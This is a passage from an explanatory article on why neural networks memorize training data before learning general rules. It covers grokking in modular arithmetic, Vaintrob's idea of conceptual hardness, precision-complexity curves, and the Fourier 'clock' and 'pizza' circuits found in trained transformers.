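# Why general algorithms are harder to reach than memorization in neural networks

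## Storing answers and finding the rule

A neural network can fit its training examples by storing the answers one by one or by computing the rule that produced them. Only a network that computes the rule will also answer correctly on examples it was not trained on. For many tasks, the rule is much shorter to write down than the list of answers, yet networks often memorize the answers early in training and learn the rule late, or never. Several lines of research address why, from experiments on very small networks to theorems about what a training method can learn.

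The standard small example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. In addition modulo 113, the count returns to zero at 113, so 60 + 70 is 17 instead of 130. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of them, about 3,831 sums, and kept the rest as test data. Accuracy on the test data shows whether the network has learned more than a list of answers.

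The task is harder than it looks to someone who already knows arithmetic. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 5 is a quantity or that it is next to 4. Training is therefore like filling in the missing entries in a large table of unfamiliar symbols, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

A *memorizing solution* is a setting of the network that stores the training answers one by one and fails on the test data. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Phillip Isola shows the purest case in a few lines of code that he calls the filing cabinet. The program stores each example with its answer and looks up that answer if the same example comes up again. A *general solution* is a setting that computes the rule, so it also answers sums that were not in the training data.

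Each answer is one of 113 equally likely numbers, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. Storing the answers to 3,831 sums therefore takes about 26,000 bits, and storing the two numbers in each sum as well would triple that. The total grows with every added example, reaching about 87,000 bits for the answers to all 113 × 113 sums.

In a common programming language, the rule is `(a+b)%113`. Its nine characters take 72 bits at eight bits each, and it covers all 12,769 sums. This somewhat understates what a network needs, because the programming language has addition and remainders built in, while a network must build both from its own parts. But the stored answers take more than 300 times as many bits, so a network's version of the rule could be many times longer and still take less space.

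### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Nanda and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its dimensions imply somewhat more than 200,000 weights. For each sum, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

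The *loss* measures how bad those probabilities are. For one example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The training loss is the average over the training examples. A network that gives 113 answers equal probability has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and the loss falls to near zero when nearly all the probability is on the right answer.

*Gradient descent* is the method that lowers the loss. At each step it works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved very slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

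w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. In practice researchers use refinements of this formula, but they also rely on a slope that depends only on the current weights and their immediate surroundings. If a change would greatly reduce the loss once a hundred other weights were in place, but does nothing before then, the slope does not move the weights toward it.

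Most of the experiments also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments the fraction is 0.1%, so a weight that receives no updates from the training data falls to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay thus favors solutions that fit the data with a small *weight norm*, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

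Whether a network finds the rule can depend on the amount of weight decay. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained more than a thousand tiny networks on strings of ones and zeros. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized the answers. With more, they memorized first and learned the rule later. With still more, training and test loss fell together, but with too much, the networks learned nothing.

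The literature uses the word *circuit* in two senses. In research on neural networks, a circuit is a part of a network that does one identifiable job, such as storing the answer to 60 + 70. In the theory of computation, a *Boolean circuit* is an arrangement of logic gates, and the number of gates is a measure of how complex a task is. Some authors use both senses within a few paragraphs.

### Grokking

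With these settings, Nanda and colleagues' network quickly reached 100% accuracy on its training sums, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

*Grokking* is a jump in accuracy on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted the training data. The name comes from *Grokking* (2022), by Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Power and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they found the effect by accident when a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

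Power and colleagues studied a dozen or so operations that each combine two symbols into a third. These included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. For each operation, they trained a two-layer transformer on a random share of the full table and tested it on the rest. The transformer had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

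Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network fitted the training data in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Following the usual advice to stop training once test loss starts rising would have ended the run after less than 0.1% of the steps the network needed to learn the rule.

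Power and colleagues deliberately made that run an extreme case to show how late the jump can come. They switched off weight decay and allowed ten times their normal number of steps. In most of their other experiments they used weight decay, which cut the amount of training data needed by more than half compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

Smaller training sets made the delay much longer. For permutations of five objects, when the training share was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy stayed close together and there was little delay.

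Power and colleagues corrupted some of the training data by swapping answers between examples, as many as 3,000 in some runs. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training data every time, including the false answers, and up to 1,000 corrupted examples did little harm to test accuracy. These networks had spare capacity for storing answers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why they learned the rule.

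In the other result, for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data but never generalized within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Written as code, this rule is barely longer than the one for addition and much shorter than the table, so a rule's being short does not guarantee that training will find it. The experiment does not show whether ten or a hundred times as many steps would have been enough.

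People have since used the word "grokking" more loosely. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a conversation published in 2023, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob found that they meant different things by it. Hänni kept to the definition of Power and colleagues, which requires the improvement on unseen inputs to be both sudden and delayed. Vaintrob used the word for any large, sudden improvement on unseen inputs, and reported that in most of the networks he had studied, this came before accuracy on the training data had passed 50%. The distinction matters because a sudden improvement and a late one may well have different causes.

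### Vaintrob's claim about general algorithms

In a 2025 LessWrong post, *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob gives a reason why general algorithms are harder to learn than memorized answers, under the heading "conceptual hardness". He writes that in most real cases general algorithms have "higher-complexity circuits", and that moving from a less efficient memorizing algorithm to a more efficient general one takes some nontrivial "insight". He connects this with grokking and with the question of what is learnable at all. His extreme case is the parity problem, which has a short rule that gradient descent cannot find in any feasible time.

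The claim that the general algorithm has more complex circuits than memorization seems to contradict the bit count, in which the rule for modular addition takes 72 bits and the stored answers take 26,000.

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the bit count compares finished solutions and Vaintrob is talking about their parts. A memorizing solution for the 3,831 training sums consists of 3,831 small circuits, and each one lowers the loss as soon as it is in place, whether or not the others exist. Each circuit takes 6.8 bits, and in a network it takes about one weight, by the rule of thumb Vaintrob gives in his conversation with Hänni. A general solution can't be divided into parts that each lower the loss on their own. The circuit that networks build for modular addition must place the numbers on a circle, combine two positions and read off the result. If any of these steps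 is missing, the error stays about the same.

The *smallest useful part* of a solution is the least of it that must be in place before the error falls noticeably. The rule is smaller than the whole table, but its smallest useful part is larger than one entry. Conceptual hardness is the difficulty of reaching a general solution that is efficient when finished but has a large smallest useful part.

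The size of the first useful part of a rule depends on which operations the learner already has. In a programming language, the three-character fragment `a+b` gives the right answer for 6,441 of the 12,769 sums, slightly more than half, even without the return to zero at 113. A network starts without an addition operation to call on, so the first useful part of the same rule is much larger.

Vaintrob states the claim in one paragraph without arguing for it. He comes closer to an argument in a follow-up post, *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*. For modular addition, he draws the memorizing circuits as less efficient but also less complex than the general ones, so the network learns them first. He reports seeing this behavior in experiments he ran with Nina Panickssery. He also calls the drawings cartoons and warns that, in general, one cannot infer the order in which a network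 learns things from the complexity and accuracy of its circuits. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis with some support in one well-studied task.

"Insight" is the word most likely to mislead, and Vaintrob puts it in quotation marks. It describes the search for the rule, in which a training method has to get from the stored answers to the rule through a stretch where small improvements give little guidance. The claim doesn't attribute an experience or a moment of understanding to the network. "Grokking" can be misread in the same way, since Power and colleagues took the word from the novelist Robert A. Heinlein, who used it for a kind of total comprehension.

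For modular addition, there is direct evidence that a network developed the rule gradually rather than discovering it suddenly. Nanda and colleagues identified the components of their trained network that did the adding, then checked when in training those components had formed. The components formed between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, while the loss on the test sums stayed flat.

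## Total size, useful parts and efficiency

Comparing the finished rule with a complete list of answers leaves out half-built solutions, because it covers only programs that make no mistakes. Dmitry Vaintrob's post on the generalization phase diagram starts from a curve that also covers imperfect programs. For each level of error, the curve gives the size of the smallest program that does at least that well.

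The error of a program here is the share of all possible inputs that it answers wrongly. The *precision-complexity curve* is then

m(e) = the size of the smallest program with error at most e

For modular addition, m(0) is at most 72 bits, the length of the full rule. The fragment `a+b` takes 24 bits and is wrong on 49.6% of the sums, so m(0.496) is at most 24 bits. A program that listed answers would need about 44,000 bits to match the fragment's accuracy. As e grows, m(e) falls or stays level, because any program that meets a strict error limit also meets a looser one.

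A reader of the post pointed out that information theorists already study this kind of curve and call it a *rate-distortion curve*. The rate is the number of bits used, and the distortion is the error tolerated. JPEG files, for example, drop fine detail from a photograph to save space. Claude Shannon's original theory concerns averages over a random source. For a single object, *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* defines the rate as the length of the shortest program that constructs a good enough copy. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004) show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that these single-object curves, unlike Shannon's, can take a wide class of shapes. So whether the error falls gradually or all at once as bits are added depends on the task.

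A program with a measured error gives an upper limit on the curve, but ruling out a smaller program is hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proves that deciding whether a small program fits given examples is NP-hard (under randomized reductions). A fast general method for this would therefore give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have no known one. Allowing errors does not make the problem easy, because it is still hard to distinguish data that a small program fits perfectly from data on which even somewhat larger programs barely beat random guessing. In Hirahara's construction, it is easy to find a formula that fits the data but hard to tell whether a short program can express it.

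That result concerns the worst cases. For typical cases, Hirahara and Nanashima show in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that approximating the minimum size within a certain factor is hard on average exactly when NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, is hard on average. Whether NP is hard on average is an open question. In practice, researchers work with upper limits on the minimum size, or with artificial tasks simple enough to work out by hand.

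### The prefix task

Vaintrob's own example is an artificial task. The inputs are strings of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters, so there are n¹⁰ of them. The task's designer picks special prefixes at random: one letter, n two-letter beginnings, n² three-letter beginnings, and so on up to n⁹ complete strings. No special prefix begins with a shorter one, so no string matches two of them. The correct answer is 1 if a string starts with a special prefix and 0 otherwise.

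Because the choice is random, a program has to store the prefixes. Vaintrob counts each as roughly one unit of size, ignoring the small difference between storing two letters and storing nine. There are nᵏ⁻¹ prefixes of length k, and each matches a fraction n⁻ᵏ of all strings, so together they cover nᵏ⁻¹ × n⁻ᵏ = 1/n of the inputs. Every length therefore adds the same amount of accuracy, but storing its prefixes takes n times as much size as storing those one letter shorter.

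With an alphabet of 100 letters, a program that always answers 0 takes almost no space and is wrong on 10% of strings. Removing each further percentage point of error takes 100 times as much space as removing the one before. The final column shows the average number of examples a single prefix would match in a training set of 100,000 strings.

| Prefix length | Number of special prefixes | Share of strings matched by each | Error after storing all up to this length | Training examples matched by each |
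|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 10 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 7% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 6% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0% | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The curve has no sharp steps because a program can store part of a group. For instance, storing half of the three-letter prefixes lowers the error from 8% to 7.5%.

Vaintrob describes such pieces of a program by their *circuit efficiency*, loosely defined as importance (the share of cases a piece handles) divided by complexity (program size). In his example, a program that conjugates French verbs has one routine for each class of regular verbs and one for each irregular verb. A programmer short of memory keeps the regular routines and drops the irregular ones, because a regular routine handles many more verbs for its size. Test accuracy would not distinguish the two kinds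 of routine, because irregular verbs appear in both training and test texts. Vaintrob therefore treats memorization and generalization as two ends of a scale.

When the pieces are small and their benefits simply add up, adding the most efficient pieces first gives the lowest error for any total size. If a program included a less efficient piece and left out a more efficient one, swapping the two would lower the error at the same size. Moving along the curve toward lower error therefore means lowering the minimum efficiency for including a piece. Vaintrob warns that even simple networks do not split neatly into separate pieces, so this is only a simplified picture of the tradeoff.

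So far, the error has been an average over all 10²⁰ strings. A learner sees only D training examples, and it can always lower its training error by 1/D by storing one of them, which takes about one unit of size. A piece of the same size that handles less than 1/D of the inputs lowers training error by less, on average. With D = 100,000, the cutoff falls between the two-letter prefixes, which match an average of ten training examples each, and the three-letter prefixes, which match an average of 0.1.

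After storing the 101 shortest prefixes, the learner still gets about 8,000 training examples wrong. Storing all 10,000 three-letter prefixes would correct about 1,000 of them, but storing those 1,000 examples directly would do the same with a tenth of the storage. The learner could use less storage by keeping only the three-letter prefixes that occur in its data, but most of these would match a single example, so each would reduce the training error no more than storing that example would. There is also little evidence in the data for preferring these prefixes, because few other training strings start with the same three letters. The learner therefore ends up with 101 prefixes and about 8,000 stored examples. It makes no mistakes on the training data and gets 8% of new strings wrong.

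More data moves the cutoff. Vaintrob uses about n³ examples, or a million for this alphabet, which makes a three-letter prefix worth exactly as much as a stored example. Another hundredfold increase makes this true of four-letter prefixes. In this task, a shortage of data keeps a learner from finding the finer regularities.

Vaintrob notes that the prefix task has no conceptual hardness. Every special prefix lowers the error as soon as it is added, whatever else the program contains, so the smallest useful part is always one prefix. A learner that keeps adding the most useful prefix it can find needs no insight to get from one program to the next. It moves straight down the precision-complexity curve, and at every stage it has the best program of that size.

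### A rule that earns nothing until it is complete

A small change to the example produces the hardness that the prefix task lacks. Suppose there are D training examples, and a single rule explains all of them. Storing one example costs 1 unit and lowers the training error by 1/D. The rule costs G units. An incomplete rule answers nothing correctly, and the complete rule answers everything correctly. If a program with nothing in it has an error of 1, the curve for the training data is

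m(e) = the smaller of (1 − e)D and G

Suppose the rule takes G = 1,000 units of size and the data has D = 100,000 examples, each of which takes one unit to store. Storing 500 examples takes fewer units than the rule, but storing more than 1,000 takes more. Fitting all the data takes 100,000 units by storage and 1,000 by the rule. Per unit of size, the finished rule lowers the error by 1/1,000 and a stored example lowers it by 1/100,000, so the rule is 100 times as efficient. In general, the rule fits the data with fewer units whenever D exceeds G, and its advantage grows with D.

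Suppose a search builds the program one unit at a time, always adding the unit that lowers the error most. Storing an example lowers the error by 1/100,000, while the first unit of the rule does not lower it at all, so the search stores an example. The same happens at every step until, after 100,000 steps, the error is zero and the search stops without having added any part of the rule. With 10 million examples, storage would take 10,000 times as many units as the rule, but the search would still not start on the rule.

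Looking further ahead helps only if the search looks far enough. In a search that tested pairs of units, two stored examples would beat two units of the rule. Detecting the rule's benefit would require testing combinations of 1,000 units, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of units in each. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from 2023, similarly notes that guessing 20 parameters at once is exponentially harder than guessing 10 parameters twice. If each parameter had ten possible values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations to try in the first case and 2 × 10¹⁰ in the second.

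Penalizing size does not solve the problem. Suppose the search minimizes the training error plus a fixed penalty for each unit. If the penalty is below 1/D, storing an example still lowers the total, while the first unit of the rule now raises it instead of leaving it unchanged. If the penalty is above 1/D, both storing an example and adding the first unit of the rule raise the total. The search then adds no units, even when the finished rule would reduce the error by much more than its total penalty.

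The smallest useful part is therefore 1,000 units for the rule and 1 unit for the memorizing solution. This is the purest form of conceptual hardness, and the precision-complexity curve shows only some of it. In this example the curve stays flat at 1,000 units from 99% error down to zero, so no program smaller than the whole rule does better than storage. Even if the curve sloped, the search could still be hard, because the best programs of 500 and 501 units may have nothing in common, and a learner that had built one would have to start over to reach the other.

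Gradient descent differs somewhat from this search because it adjusts all the weights a little at every step, so it can work on many parts at once. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* still describes it as a greedy search that refines whatever already lowers the loss, and reports an experiment in support. The experiment combined images of handwritten digits with patterns so that the digit and the pattern always indicated the same label. Either feature was enough to solve the task, and the two were designed to be about equally complex. The network learned both at comparable rates. A search for the smallest sufficient program would not have needed the second feature.

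Each feature was useful on its own, so the experiment does not test what happens to a rule with no useful parts. The companion experiment on modular addition also fits a greedy search less well, because circuits often formed in pairs or triples, whereas a purely greedy search would mostly form them one at a time.

In the all-or-nothing task, a learner that only made changes that each improved its results could never get from the stored answers to the rule. Networks trained on modular addition can first memorize the answers and later learn the rule, which is called grokking, so real rules can be less extreme than the one in this example. Either a partial version of the addition rule already lowers the training loss slightly, or training reaches the rule in some other way.

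### Which kind of size

The units in these examples are undefined. Researchers measure complexity in several ways, which often but not always agree. Vaintrob's post treats these measures as roughly interchangeable for its purposes.

Vaintrob mostly uses the size of a Boolean circuit, the number of logic gates needed to compute the answer. Adding two numbers modulo 113 takes on the order of a hundred gates. Hirahara notes that a circuit of s gates can be written out in roughly s log s bits, so storing an arbitrary list of 3,831 answers, which is 26,000 bits long, takes at least a thousand gates. The rule still needs fewer gates than the list, but its advantage is smaller than in the comparison of program lengths, because a circuit needs separate gates for every operation, whereas a program can reuse the same instruction many times.

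*Description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program for the job, also called Kolmogorov complexity. No method can compute it in general, although any actual program gives an upper limit. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) connect this measure to the principle of *minimum description length*. It says that the best model M for data D is the one that minimizes

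H(D | M) + C(M)

where C(M) is the size of the model in bits and H(D | M) is the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the model is available. For the training sums, a lookup table brings H(D | M) to zero but itself takes the full 26,000 bits, so nothing has been saved. In terms of efficiency, a stored answer saves exactly one bit for each bit it costs. The 72-bit rule saves about 360.

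A task's complexity can also be measured by how likely a randomly chosen program is to perform it. The lower the probability, the more complex the task, so a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ counts as 50 bits. For a trained network, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines a local version, the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in a neighborhood of the trained weights where the network still behaves well. Measures based on probability can rank tasks differently from program length. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), networks with random weights are biased, on average, towards functions that give nearly every input the same answer, and adding layers strengthens that bias. The bias does not favor a rule that answers 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, even if the rule's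 code is short.

Weight decay acts on the weight norm, so some researchers use the norm to measure how efficient a circuit is. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines an efficient circuit as one that produces high scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. But the norm is a flawed measure of complexity. DeMoss and colleagues compare a network whose weights are all 10 with one whose weights are all 1. Their norms differ by a factor of ten, but both are equally simple to describe. Counting the weights is no better, because training doesn't change their number.

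For modular addition, the rule is much smaller in total than memorization, whether measured in gates or bits. The claim about the smallest useful part depends more on the choice of language. In a language with built-in addition, `a+b` takes 24 bits, hardly more than the 20 or so for a stored sum and the two numbers that identify it, so the conceptual hardness almost disappears. Theorists often disregard such differences because switching programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount. In a task this small, however, that fixed amount includes all the bits needed to build addition.

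### Compressed size during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues tested whether a network's description length falls when it finds the rule. They trained small transformers on 20% or 30% of the addition, subtraction, multiplication and division tables modulo 113. At many points during training, they compressed the weights and recorded the size of the compressed file, which is an upper limit on the network's complexity.

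Compressing the raw weights reveals almost nothing, because the file size hardly changes during training. The weights start out random, training adds more noise, and random numbers do not compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify each network first. They round its weights to a coarse grid and, where it saves space, replace each table of weights with the sum of a few simple patterns. For example, a table of 128 by 512 weights has 65,536 entries, but ten such patterns can approximate it with about 6,400 numbers. They then compress the result with a program called bzip2. An automatic search looks for the settings that give the smallest file without changing the training loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

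The main results use a tolerance of 1, which is loose. A network with a training loss near zero gives the right answers a probability close to 100%. At a loss of 1, the typical probability is about 37%, still far above the chance level of less than 1%. The file size therefore corresponds to a point on the rate-distortion curve some way from zero error. DeMoss and colleagues found the same pattern with other tolerances.

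When networks were trained with *regularization*, which pushes them toward simpler weights, their compressed size rose while they memorized the training data and fell as they began to answer unseen sums correctly. Without regularization, the compressed size rose during memorization and stayed high, and the networks never learned the rule. These results match the bit count for modular addition.

Part of the fall could come from the way DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks. Besides weight decay, their method adds noise to the weights and penalizes *spectral entropy*, a measure of how many independent patterns a table of weights uses. The noise makes coarse rounding harmless, and the penalty reduces the number of patterns, so both favor networks that this compression method handles well. (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the same term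 for a quantity computed from a network's activations instead of its weights, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.) But the penalty was active from the start, so the pressure toward compressible weights does not explain why the compressed size rose until the networks had memorized their data.

The measured size also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall was no longer visible in networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. Even with the better method, the compressed networks are much larger than the rule itself. They also used the compressed size to calculate an upper bound on the error on unseen inputs. By their formula, a network trained on 20% of the table would have to fit into about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes, for the bound to be informative, and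 none of their networks was that small.

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. The timing is consistent with this, but also with a network that first builds the rule and then removes the stored answers it no longer needs. In that case, the file would shrink because the network had already found the rule. File size measures everything in the network together, including stored answers and unfinished pieces of the rule, and in Nanda and colleagues' run the two coexisted for thousands of epochs.

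## How a network adds: the parts of a general circuit

Researchers have to know what the rule looks like in a network's weights before they can separate it from the stored answers. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for addition modulo 113 by reverse-engineering a trained network. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total.

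### Addition as rotation

For example, with a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 can be placed evenly around a circle, one-seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) apart. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, sums of 7 or more wrap around without a separate step.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the unit circle. For example, consider the sum 3 + 5, which is 1 modulo 7.

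| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the total. With x and y for the two angles,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.62

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.78

The point with these coordinates sits at 51.4°, the position of the number 1.

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which is 1 when c has the same angle as the total and falls as the angle between them grows.

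| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer wins by a comfortable margin when the circle holds only a few numbers. With 113 numbers, neighbors are only 3.2° apart and the margin almost disappears. For 60 + 70 modulo 113, the right answer, 17, scores 1, while 16 and 18 score 0.9985. To make 17 ten times as probable as either neighbor, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 1,500.

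Networks get around this by using several circles. On a circle with *frequency* k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the basic angle, so the numbers wrap around the circle k times. The score becomes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Because 113 is prime, the gap between the right answer and the best-scoring wrong answers is only 0.0015 at every frequency, but different wrong answers come that close at different frequencies. At frequency 14, the best-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113. At frequency 35, they are 42 away. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on others, so adding the scores singles out the right one.

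Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, score 2.59. That gap of 2.41 is about 1,500 times as large as the gap with a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a sum of cosine waves at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been slight interference. These interventions are better evidence than the wave patterns alone, because a pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network does not use.

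### What has to fit together

Even one frequency helps only when several parts of the network agree:

- The embedding, the list of numbers that stands for each input symbol, has to place all 113 symbols around a circle in the right order.
- The combination step has to turn the positions of a and b into the position of their sum.
- The readout, which produces the scores, has to place the 113 possible answers around a matching circle.
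- All three have to use the same frequency. A readout at frequency 14 gets no help from a total computed at frequency 35.

A stored answer is useful by itself, but a good embedding is useful only with the parts of the circuit that combine a and b. Knowing a without b gives no information about the answer, because each answer appears exactly once in every row of the addition table.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, shows these requirements in their simplest form. He writes down by hand the weights of a two-layer network that adds. Each of its neurons, the units in the middle of the network, adds one weight for a and one for b, squares the result, and passes it on to every possible answer c through a third weight. For modulus p, the three weights are

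weight for a: cos(2πka/p + φ₁)

weight for b: cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

weight for c: cos(2πkc/p + φ₃)

The *phases* φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ set where on the circle each wave starts. Squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. Each neuron's output includes one useful wave, which peaks at c = a + b, and several unwanted ones. Gromov chooses the phases at random, except that φ₁ + φ₂ must equal φ₃. This condition aligns the neurons' useful waves, so they add up, while the unwanted waves start at random points and largely cancel. With more neurons, the unwanted waves cancel more completely and accuracy rises.

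For addition modulo 97 with 500 neurons, these three lines and a set of random phases determine all 145,500 weights. The rule is therefore as easy to write down as network weights as it is in a programming language. Gromov's networks, trained by gradient descent, reached nearly the same weights as his formula, with phases that canceled the unwanted waves better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many numbers and reports that networks trained on sums of four numbers learn similar waves.

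The formula covers any rule that transforms a and b separately and then adds the results, such as a² + b². Gromov found no formula for multiplication, although his networks learned it. He also tried a³ + ab² + b, which Power and colleagues' transformers never learned to generalize. His much simpler networks failed on it too, even when trained on more than 90% of the table. He knew of no way to predict which operations a network would learn.

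Gromov's network also gives a rough size for the smallest useful part. With p = 113, a single neuron needs 3 × 113 = 339 weights that follow matching waves, whereas storing one answer takes about one weight by Vaintrob's rule of thumb. The phases must also line up. If φ₃ is a quarter turn away from φ₁ + φ₂, the neuron contributes nothing to the right answer on average, and if it is further off, the neuron makes the loss worse.

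However, the circuit is less extreme than the all-or-nothing rule in the earlier example. The strength of the useful wave is the product of three sets of weights, so if each set has reached 10% of its final size, the wave has 0.1% of its final strength. That small benefit still gives gradient descent a slope to follow. The loss can also fall before the network has several frequencies. With one complete frequency and its scores multiplied by five, a network would give the right answer a probability of about 5% instead of 0.9%, and the loss would fall from 4.7 to 3.0. The right answer would still be only slightly more likely than the next most likely one.

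### The clock and the pizza

A network can carry out the combination step in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the procedure described above the *clock*. The clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and a transformer can do this with *attention*, the part that sets how much each input symbol contributes. When the researchers fixed these contributions so that attention could no longer multiply, the networks still learned to add, using a different procedure named the *pizza*.

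The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. This point lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of topping belongs to. It can do that with absolute values, which ordinary neurons produce easily. The score for answer c is

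|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor weakens the pizza method because it is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where their midpoint is near the center and all the lines meet. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually not on opposite sides of another. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

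Many networks used neither procedure in its clean form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% had embeddings that formed clear circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later work.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the clock and the pizza as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split up this way, but each frequency still narrows the choice. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and the numbers reached from it in steps of 8, such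 as 9 and 25. Frequency 35 gives high scores to 17 and the numbers reached from it in steps of 42, and only 17 scores well at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo 113 give a gap of more than 0.6 between the right answer and every wrong answer at least 95% of the time. Training can therefore succeed with many different combinations. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies for this modulus, and a large share of these would work. The training method influences the choice. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with a changed learning rule depended on more frequencies than those trained in the usual way.

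Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They compared 703 trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in their first layer of neurons. Both kinds added the positions of a and b, as in the pizza procedure. In both, the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza alone.

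If the new analysis is right, the trigonometric identities in the worked example describe the network's overall computation better than they describe how its first layer works. The findings about circles, shared frequencies and wave-shaped scores still hold, as do the results of Nanda and colleagues' interventions. The new analysis assumes that each neuron follows a single frequency, so it does not explain the networks whose embeddings form other shapes.

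### Watching the circuit grow

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two measures. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the general circuit becomes useful by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorized answers are spread across all the frequencies and mostly survive the removal, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit for its training answers.

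The two measures divide the run into three phases.

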